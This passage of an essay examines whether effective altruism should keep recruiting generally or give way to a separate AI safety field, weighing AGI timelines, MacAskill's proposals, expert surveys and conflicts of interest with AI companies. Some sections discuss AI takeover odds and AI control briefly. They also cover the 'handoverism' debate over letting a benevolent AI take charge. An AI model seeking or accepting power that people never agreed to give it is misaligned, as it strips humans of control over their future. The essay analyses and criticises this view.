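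If the panel's median date is right, about 24 years remain. A general recruit would have about 19 useful years and a specialist 22, and the specialist route would have to recruit up to a fifth more people to do better. Recruiting generalists would then be a reasonable choice.

If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027, less than two years from now. A student who takes her first AI safety course now would not finish her training in time, and neither would a student in an EA group. Money should therefore go to people who can already do the work, such as security engineers, civil servants and experienced researchers willing to change jobs. Recruiting students would matter only if the shortest forecasts turn out to be wrong, or if there is still useful work to do after these systems arrive.

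An organiser who gives even odds to having one year left and having 24 should choose between student groups as if there were 24, because neither kind of group would help if only one year were left. The case for specialised student recruitment is strongest if the time left is somewhere in between, when a specialist would be ready and a generalist would not. A deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project wants, would make longer horizons more likely and so strengthen the case for general groups.

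### Committing in advance to change back

80,000 Hours chose to focus on AGI partly because of such forecasts. A commenter on the EA Forum, untanglerfish, suggested that the organization publicly commit in advance to broadening again if the forecasts proved wrong, for example if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. People who work on other causes would then know that AI safety could not take over the EA ecosystem irreversibly.

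In its announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely path. It also warned that it would have a fairly high threshold for changing its overall approach, but gave no numbers. Numbers would help because staff who have spent years on AGI will find it hard to judge neutrally whether it still deserves their attention.

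If 80,000 Hours had tied its strategy to forecasters' dates for advanced AI, it might have broadened its focus in 2025 and narrowed it again in 2026. Investment and benchmark results are steadier triggers for changing strategy, but neither directly measures danger. A model could, for example, fail a benchmark and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

A promise to return to other causes would also get harder to keep each year. 80,000 Hours' advice on careers outside AI will go out of date, and the staff who understand those subjects may leave. The promise would be more credible if the organisation, or someone it supports, kept a small team working on other causes in the meantime.

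One critic thought 80,000 Hours had in effect declared that it had finished comparing causes. Koehler replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim for. That is true, but someone still has to check from time to time whether it is the right outcome, and the proposed commitment would set a date for doing so.

### MacAskill's three futures for EA

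MacAskill wanted the general movement to use its flexibility now. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he described three directions it could take once AI safety had its own institutions:

1. EA could fade away, having helped people notice the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else. He met this attitude mostly among people working on AI safety.
2. It could return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.
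3. It could take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, including the many problems that AI safety usually leaves out.

He favoured the last. The problems he had in mind included AI welfare (whether AI systems can suffer, and how people should treat them if so) and AI character (how an AI system should behave in situations its makers cannot foresee). They also included the danger that a small group could use AI to seize a country, the effect of AI persuasion on public debate, and the rules for using resources in space. He would keep the existing causes alongside these.

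His proposed shares were rough, but they show how large a change he wanted:

| Part of EA | Proposed share |
|---|---|
| Course content on causes beyond AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health | 30% or more |
| Online debate about preparing for a world with AGI | About 50% |
| People working mainly on the newer causes | About 15%, rising to 30% or more |
| People considering a move to them in a few years | 50% or more |

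The last row is a proposal to keep g high. MacAskill did not expect most people to move into the new areas at once, because these areas had few organisations, fellowships or jobs. He compared them with biosecurity and AI takeover risk around 2014. For a while, a few people would do the early research and build institutions, and others would follow other careers until there were openings in the new areas.

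He thought these areas would gain more from another recruit than technical AI safety would. AI safety already had fellowships such as MATS, and some employers were offering new researchers about $1 million a year including shares, but hardly anyone was training people to prevent AI-enabled coups. He also thought the new areas particularly needed EA's habits of thought.

MacAskill supported CEA's principles-first policy but feared that people could use it to justify keeping the same list of causes. A movement can be neutral between causes and still put most of its effort into one. He compared such a movement to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back companies in any industry. He believed it had recently given about 90 per cent of its places to AI companies because it expected them to make the most money.

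His argument about students reverses the usual conclusion from short forecasts. In 2025 he reasoned that a typical 20-year-old member would start contributing to AI safety in 2028 at best. She would miss the period when extra safety researchers mattered most if AGI came before then. If it came later, the risk of a takeover would be lower, and the other problems would matter relatively more. Some of those problems, such as the rights of AI systems, would also remain after it was settled whether people could control AI. The AI Futures Project's latest dates have strengthened his argument since then.

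MacAskill thought the best objection was that AI safety groups were growing rapidly, and that a campus with only an EA group would miss out on that growth. He therefore preferred having both groups where possible, with shared events about preparing for AGI, and wanted AI safety groups to cover the neglected topics too. BlueDot Impact had already added AI-enabled coups to the reading for one of its courses. If specialist organisations keep doing this, students will not need a general movement to discover these problems, although BlueDot is unlikely to cover topics such as insect welfare.

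He also wanted EA to spend relatively more effort on improving its culture and less on growing. He borrowed a formula from economics to explain why:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

In MacAskill's formula, the good that EA does (V) depends on its money (K), its members' work (L), and its culture, institutions and knowledge (A). He set the weight given to money (α) below one half. If money and work both double, so do V and the gain from any given percentage improvement in A. MacAskill expected donations and the number of trained people to increase quickly, so he thought that using them well was becoming more valuable. A change in culture can also redirect experienced people within months, while recruitment takes years. He noted that he was not an economist, that money cannot replace people as easily as the formula implies, and that returns probably diminish as a movement grows. With diminishing returns,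 the gain from improving A would still rise as money and work increase, but more slowly.

### Objections to the new causes

Toby Ord argued that the new causes can still be important even if an AI takeover is very likely, and they therefore prepare for a world that humans will probably not control. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a takeover, and a 90 per cent chance that humanity wastes most of the future even if it avoids one. The chance of a nearly ideal future is then 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10 per cent. Halving both risks, to 45 per cent each, raises it to 55 per cent of 55 per cent, or about 30 per cent.

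MacAskill had imagined a less balanced case, with a 90 per cent chance of takeover and a loss of half the future's value from everything else. The expected value is 5 per cent of the best possible future. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises it to 50 per cent, while halving both problems raises it to 41 per cent. He still favoured working on both, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. This conclusion depends on whether the other problems would remain after a safe transition. One commenter expected superintelligent AI to make the decisions instead of humans, whether the outcome was good or bad, in which case work on preserving democracy might have little effect on what followed.

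Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that some of these problems might be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for decades. Protecting AI welfare, for instance, may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long sought. If EA builds a movement around these problems, its members' jobs and status will depend on believing that they have good approaches, and they may resist the conclusion that only a long pause would help. Specialists have the same incentive to defend their own field, so MacAskill's plan could recreate the inflexibility that a general movement is supposed to avoid.

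MacAskill supported slowing AI down but thought that the first extra months would help most. He guessed that extending the period of fastest progress from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as extending it from one decade to two, and would be far easier to achieve. Wei Dai replied that this changes when several problems all need solutions. In his example, the chance of solving one problem is:

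f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

In this example, the chance of solving one problem is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after a ten-year pause and 87.5 per cent after a twenty-year pause, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such problems, the chance of solving all of them rises from about 6 per cent to 32 per cent and then to 59 per cent, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Success requires solving all four, and partial progress counts for nothing. That seems too strict for a problem like public persuasion, where a modest improvement would still help, but it is more plausible for a coup, which a country either prevents or does not.

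Nick Laing objected that useful organisations take many years to build, and that someone who has gained influence in animal welfare or AI may lose it by leaving for the next idea. He listed recent successes, including $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, as evidence that EA was doing well without a steady supply of new causes. MacAskill replied that many movements stop changing and so do much less good than they could have, as he thought environmentalists had by opposing nuclear power. Both can be right, because the argument for moving to a new cause is strongest for students and for researchers whose skills transfer, and weakest for someone running a successful charity.

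Another commenter worried about sending more people into fields with hardly any mentors and no quick way to learn from mistakes, because their early errors could shape the whole field. The commenter agreed with MacAskill that most people could keep in mind moving into such fields later, perhaps in three or four years. By the AI Futures Project's forecast, that may be too late, so waiting makes sense only if the slower forecasts are closer to the truth.

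### What has followed

Zabel, whose 2022 memo had argued for recruiting more through existential risk and less through EA, agreed with MacAskill that the shift had now gone too far. She added that many people who had gone quiet in EA still held its values and were working on AI. An Open Philanthropy staff member invited applications for projects to build up the areas on MacAskill's list. He said the team was open to funding more such projects than it received applications for, so the new causes were shorter of people with plans than of funding.

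MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed a year of its work on subjects such as AI character. He argued that character matters because AI systems will increasingly advise political leaders, run research and help people make moral decisions. Designers might have to decide, for example, what a system should do if someone orders it to help seize power. He reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had teams working on character, though as far as he knew Google DeepMind did not. AI companies have commercial reasons to employ such teams, so their existence doesn't show that his proposal for EA succeeded.

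The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* describes a return to growth, so the prediction that EA would simply fade looks wrong so far. But CEA's totals include people who joined because of malaria, animal welfare or ordinary AI safety, and therefore don't show how many have taken up the newer problems. Even a few people might matter for AI character, since MacAskill thought that only a handful, even within the leading companies, were deciding how systems used by millions should behave.

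## What happens to reasoning and shared values

If a handful of people decide how an AI system should behave, much depends on how they reason and what they value. Koehler's first reason for continuing to support EA was that she thought a general movement encouraged more critical thinking, curiosity and ethical seriousness than a single field would.

### Who asks whether the work is worth doing

Koehler argued that members of an EA group feel able to ask whether AI safety as a whole is a good idea, because they have at least nominally agreed to look for the best way of doing good. She thought the same question would be awkward among people who have all built careers in AI safety. She admitted that EA had sometimes encouraged groupthink by accident, but she expected groupthink to be worse in separate fields.

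She gave a similar answer to people who blamed effective altruists for speeding up AI. She thought that even if they were right, moving money from EA to AI safety could make the problem worse, because AI safety groups would then hear less from effective altruists who doubted that the work was helping.

The commenter who worked on a team covering several causes thought standards were already slipping in some fields. When someone asked where, the commenter preferred not to name organisations and described a general impression about incentives. Those incentives are a plausible reason to expect a decline, but the commenter gave no documented case of one. The commenter was more specific about the benefits of a mixed team. For example, global health researchers there became more willing to consider risky projects, and climate researchers had to compare climate change with other dangers.

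Suppose an AI safety researcher concludes that her field already has all the money it can use well. If she says so publicly, her colleagues may lose their grants and her own expertise may become less valuable. People who build the general movement have similar interests, and CEA's staff would find it just as hard to say publicly that EA was no longer worth building. Koehler's argument works best for ordinary members of the movement, whose salaries don't depend on the answer.

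Among the student groups Jeyapragasan had worked with, those focused on AI safety had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and raising the subject there felt slightly unnatural. He thought organisers could easily justify raising it, because AI alignment is confusing and researchers get little feedback on whether their ideas work. He also had the impression, with low confidence, that the most involved students were asking how to reduce existential risk as much as possible rather than which problem was most interesting. A field can therefore keep some of EA's habits. But he doubted that a group would keep them unless its organisers cared strongly about the long-term result, so AI safety groups may still need organisers with EA's motives.

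*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes what could happen without such people. Its author had met several graduates of BlueDot Impact's course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk from AI. The course's most accessible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophes. A few conversations are weak evidence about a course that thousands have taken, but they show how a field could grow by adding people who don't know why its founders started it.

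A commenter on the essay described how an organisation might lose its purpose while seeking influence. It might keep gathering influence and never decide it was time to use it. It might also hire outsiders for their connections, which could gradually change its culture until the staff who cared most about existential risk left. The commenter thought the most likely problem was status. Effective altruists gain status among themselves by being frugal and reducing existential risk, but people in Washington gain it by working on whatever is in the news.

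The essay suggested that people in AI safety should regularly compare their projects with work on factory farming or child deaths, and explain why theirs matter more. This would force them to say how a project reduces existential risk. An AI safety organisation outside EA could do this too, but it would have little reason to start.

### Blind spots in the general movement

EA's principles did not stop its leaders from deferring to their main funder, as the leaders admitted in the 2023 questionnaire. The principles also did not lead the movement to expose Bankman-Fried. In another case, the organisation that then housed CEA bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. Torres (2026) says in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that most members found out only through Torres's critical tweet. Torres is a hostile critic who calls EA a cult, but the example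 is still relevant because members can't question a decision they haven't heard about.

MacAskill helped found the movement, which makes his account more damaging to Koehler's argument. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he wrote that most of EA's leading thinkers seemed to have abandoned the movement. They still produced plenty of analysis, but mostly in person, in private Slack channels and in unpublished documents. Very few people were trying to identify new causes for EA because everyone was busy with existing ones. He thought this could be reversed, since LessWrong had declined similarly and recovered after a relaunch.

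The movement also loses critics when people from other causes leave. A commenter on Barnes's post had heard people in global health at EA conferences wonder whether they still belonged. If they leave, AI safety researchers in EA will mostly meet each other, and they will face little more scrutiny of their assumptions than they would in a separate field.

A separate field can bring in people who know things that effective altruists don't. When Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, respondents wanted information security specialists most, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Someone who has spent years defending computer networks will notice weaknesses in a safety plan that a moral philosopher would miss. Respondents also complained about unhelpful research and the lack of any framework for assessing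 plans to align AI, and their suggestions included a journal. The field still lacked the professional standards that a separate field is supposed to provide.

A later survey of 17 prominent experts also suggests that AI safety needed outsiders. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, their main complaints about the AI safety community were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular".

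Professional standards and cause-neutral questioning help people catch different mistakes. A good reviewer can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but will rarely ask whether the money would have done more good fighting malaria. As AI safety becomes a separate field, its researchers will probably get better at checking their work and worse at asking whether it deserves priority. As Koehler accepted, that loss matters less to people who are justifiably sure that AI should come first.

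### Do effective altruists do better AI safety work?

MacAskill also relayed an argument others had made to him, that even if only AI safety and biosecurity mattered, "EA-types" tended to achieve far more than other people. The explanation is that the most valuable work usually comes from understanding the whole problem and noticing something important that almost nobody is doing. His examples were information security and AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users. Such work can also require personal sacrifice. He said the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, gave up much of his family's wealth to be able to speak freely.

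Many of the other examples were too sensitive to publish, so MacAskill quoted a list by Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker. It names 13 influential people who have posted or commented on the EA Forum and whom Parikh considers at least "EA-adjacent". They include Nanda, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. Parikh said most of them worked on technical safety, but he thought the pattern was roughly the same in AI governance.

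Greenblatt has argued separately that longtermist community-building deserves more money and effort. He wrote that "flexible, impact-obsessed people are very useful" and that community-building often brings them in, especially through retreats, which make the problem feel real. He thought MATS was good but reached somewhat different people at a different stage. He blamed Open Philanthropy for underfunding community-building and for hiring many of its best organisers as grantmakers, where he thought they achieved less. He called this a "slightly hot take" and wanted to raise the status of community-building. His criticism shows that people close to the movement sometimes challenge its main funder in public.

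Parikh's list is good evidence that people close to EA have done important work, but it can't show that they do better work than others. Most early entrants to AI safety came through EA, so most early successes would have too, even if effective altruists had no special talent for it. Suppose that 100 people entered the field in its early years, 90 of them through EA:

| | Through EA | Another way |
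|---|---|---|
| People who entered | 90 | 10 |
| Outstanding researchers, if both groups do equally well | 9 | 1 |
| Outstanding researchers, if the others are twice as likely to succeed | 9 | 2 |

In the last row, the outsiders are twice as good on average, but nine of the eleven outstanding researchers come from EA. To compare the groups, Parikh would also need to count the people in each who achieved little.

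The list deliberately excludes people who did not come through EA, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI whose warnings made concern about AI risk much more respectable. Posting on the EA Forum is also weak evidence that someone came through EA, because people who become prominent in AI safety for other reasons may well end up posting there. Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous AI years before anyone coined the name "effective altruism", so he influenced EA more than it influenced him.

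Even a real difference in success rates would not show what caused it. EA might teach people to look for neglected problems, or it might attract people who already do. If it mainly attracts such people, an AI safety group could recruit them and get the same work. A training programme could test part of this by asking reviewers to rate its fellows' research without knowing who wrote it, then comparing the scores of fellows with similar experience who had and had not been involved in EA. The reviewers should include some people from outside EA, since researchers who share EA's assumptions may overrate work that relies on those assumptions.

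Another reason Shlegeris gave MacAskill for wanting EA-minded colleagues is that people collaborate better when they have common intellectual ground. This seems right for a small team trying to work fast. But if everyone in a field starts from the same assumptions, they will find it harder to notice if those assumptions are wrong.

### What the experts thought in 2023

Justen and colleagues asked more directly whether, among equally talented people interested in AI safety, engaging with EA generally makes their work better or worse. The average answer was 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A score of 4 was presumably neutral and 4.9 mildly positive, since answers to another question averaged 4.0 and were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable.

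About five respondents said that sustained contact with EA improved people's work, for example by helping them reason better, take risks seriously and choose sensible priorities. Others said this contact could hurt by associating people with something cultish, an accusation AFP was still reporting in November 2026. They also thought it sometimes steered promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

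Of the 54 experts the organisers contacted, only 19 replied, and 14 answered this question. With so few answers, chance alone could have moved the average by about 0.6 in either direction. Selection is a bigger problem. Justen and colleagues warned that CEA was less likely to know experts who think EA makes people's work worse. The result therefore shows mild approval from a group that probably already leaned towards EA.

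The respondents also gave their views on how the field should relate to the movement:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should most EA-branded organisations that want to help AI safety drop the brand? | A majority agreed |
| Should the top 20 universities have separate EA and AI safety groups? | A majority agreed |
| Should the top 100 universities have them too? | Uncertain |
| Should field-builders try to make some EA principles a core part of AI safety? | Divided |
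| How do people outside EA who do important AI safety work view it? | Evenly split, with several neutral |
| What share of EA's resources should go to AI safety over the next one to two years? | From about 20% to about 100% |

The leaders polled before the Meta Coordination Forum were only slightly keener on making EA principles central to AI safety, with an average of 4.6 out of 7, even though many of them ran EA organisations. The experts' answers are consistent if they thought EA's ideas helped individual researchers but its name hurt organisations.

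Experts in governance agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that the field should include many more people from outside EA. Each group had only 11 members, with three people in both, so the difference may be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because policy work requires persuading people who don't share EA's assumptions, while a technical researcher can do good work with a few like-minded colleagues.

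### When values change a decision

Someone who only wants to survive and someone who cares about all sentient beings both want to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they can work on the same security team for years without discovering that they disagree. Gledhill wanted the people making decisions about AI in a later period, which he called "crunch time", to hold EA values.

Suppose a company could release a superhuman AI system now, with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or wait ten years and reduce the chance to 5 per cent. If all goes well, the system will cure most diseases. Suppose also that the 70-year-old has a 25 per cent chance of dying of ordinary causes during the wait, and Nadia a 1 per cent chance. The table gives the chance of a good outcome from three points of view.

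| Whose point of view | Release now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A 70-year-old who wants to live to see the cures | 90% | 71% |
| Nadia, if she wants the same for herself | 90% | 94% |
| Someone who wants humanity to survive | 90% | 95% |

The 70-year-old should want the company to hurry, while Nadia should want it to wait, even if she cares nothing for future generations, because her interests happen to match theirs. A field full of young people who fear for their lives could therefore make many of the same choices as a field full of longtermists. But senior executives and politicians, who are often older, may decide when to release the system.

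Even Nadia's interests give little guidance on other questions. If AI systems can suffer, protecting them may cost their makers money. People who care only about their own survival have no reason to accept that cost, unless mistreatment makes the systems more dangerous. They also have little reason to care how people use resources in distant parts of space, though this could matter enormously to someone who cares about everyone who might live there.

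Most AI safety jobs do not raise these questions. A security engineer can protect a model from theft without any view about moral status, but colleagues who decide how the model should treat its users, or whether it can refuse a task, need one. It may therefore be fine to recruit most of the field without regard to moral philosophy, provided that some people with broader values go into the jobs that involve such decisions.

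### The charge that EA would hand over the future

EA's impartial values also worry some people who take AI risk seriously. In November 2026, Williams argued in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, that EA had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead.

The next month, Williams defined "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then direct the future of the species (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). Williams called this belief mainstream in EA, though not unique to it, and cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams also said that the general public strongly opposes it.

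In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes handover from "successionism", a much rarer view that welcomes human extinction if something better follows. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the people Teslo had met. One of them, who was building AI at a large company, said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Someone like him could count as a supporter of handover, although he sounded more resigned to it than in favor of it.

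Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander's defence of handover. Alexander wrote that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of its benevolence, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's condition doesn't resolve either question, since even a perfectly benevolent AI could take power that most people had never agreed to give it.

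In another AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians count happiness equally, whoever has it, so if AI systems could be far happier than people, some utilitarians might accept being replaced. But an impartial longtermist has little reason to hurry. As in the example of the company, a ten-year delay is tiny compared with a very long future, and it lowers the chance of losing that future. Hendrycks's concern is therefore stronger when applied to the choice between a future run by humans and one run by AIs than as an explanation of why companies are racing.

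In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) collected several denials by AI company staff that they wanted to hand control to AI. Dario Amodei rejected an Axios report that he and Anthropic wanted to surrender human free will to AI. Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, and the closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide that Amodei may never have approved. Jan Leike of Anthropic also rejected handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wanted people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, though he expected them to lose control on the current path. Williams did not believe Amodei's denial, and thought that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders justified the suspicion.

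Apart from not building superintelligent AI, Mowshowitz knew of no plan that avoided handover without leading to something worse. He thought most AI companies knew that people did not want a handover but had nothing better to offer. If so, handover is a problem for anyone who builds superintelligence, including companies with few ties to EA. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who argued that incentives lead organisations to speed up the arrival of powerful AI, whatever goals they start with.

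Williams's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about who advises AI companies than as an explanation of what the companies will do. If many of these advisers think rule by a good AI would be acceptable, they may give up too early on keeping people in charge. Separating AI safety from EA would not solve this problem, because Teslo's estimate was about the AI safety community itself.

### Would a separate field be more independent?

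The same people move between the movement's funders and the AI companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one such move. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, with a special focus on AI. He then left to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He showed his post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he spoke only for himself. The move was not improper, and Anthropic may make better decisions with him there, but renaming the field would not widen the pool of people from which both organisations hire.

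The money also comes from a few sources. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) lists grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on controlling superhuman AI, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and Britain's Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, companies, investors and philanthropists. A separate AI safety field would still get much of its money from Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, or from the companies it is supposed to scrutinise, though governments are a partial alternative.

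Jacobin accuses effective altruists of claiming to care about distant strangers while increasingly giving their money to one another. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell for 2026. It fits AI safety better, where grantmakers, trainers and researchers often come from the same community.

Shares in AI companies create a more direct conflict of interest. A 1 per cent fall from Anthropic's offering price takes about $1.1 billion off the value of the shares its founders have pledged to give away. A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, even if it believes a long pause would be safer. Malaria charities may have the same hope, but nobody relies on them to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe. The conflict is therefore most serious in AI safety, the field that separation is supposed to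 make independent.

Transformer reports that Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. If that had happened, he said, one might think something was going wrong. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought outsiders could hardly know whether to trust the community's stated motives, because acting on those motives often has the same results as deliberately seeking power.

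Some critics of Anthropic see benefits in working closely with it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but lists several points in its favour, including that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If CA23 is right, these are real advantages, but people who own Anthropic shares or hope for donations from its founders are poorly placed to judge whether the advantages justify the risks.

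AI safety could become more independent by recruiting people who don't rely on it for income or status, such as tenured academics, civil servants and security specialists who could easily find work elsewhere. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wanted to go further and ally AI safety with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that such a coalition would eventually drop existential risk, and that a badly run popular movement would damage the field's reputation for expertise. McCoy's allies would be independent of the AI companies but would have their own priorities. Outside experts are a safer choice for judging research, though a wider coalition may be more useful for getting a law passed.

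Organisations can also reduce the conflict without finding new allies. An institute that tests AI models could publish how much of its income comes from people who hold shares in AI companies, and refuse money from shareholders of any company whose models it tests.
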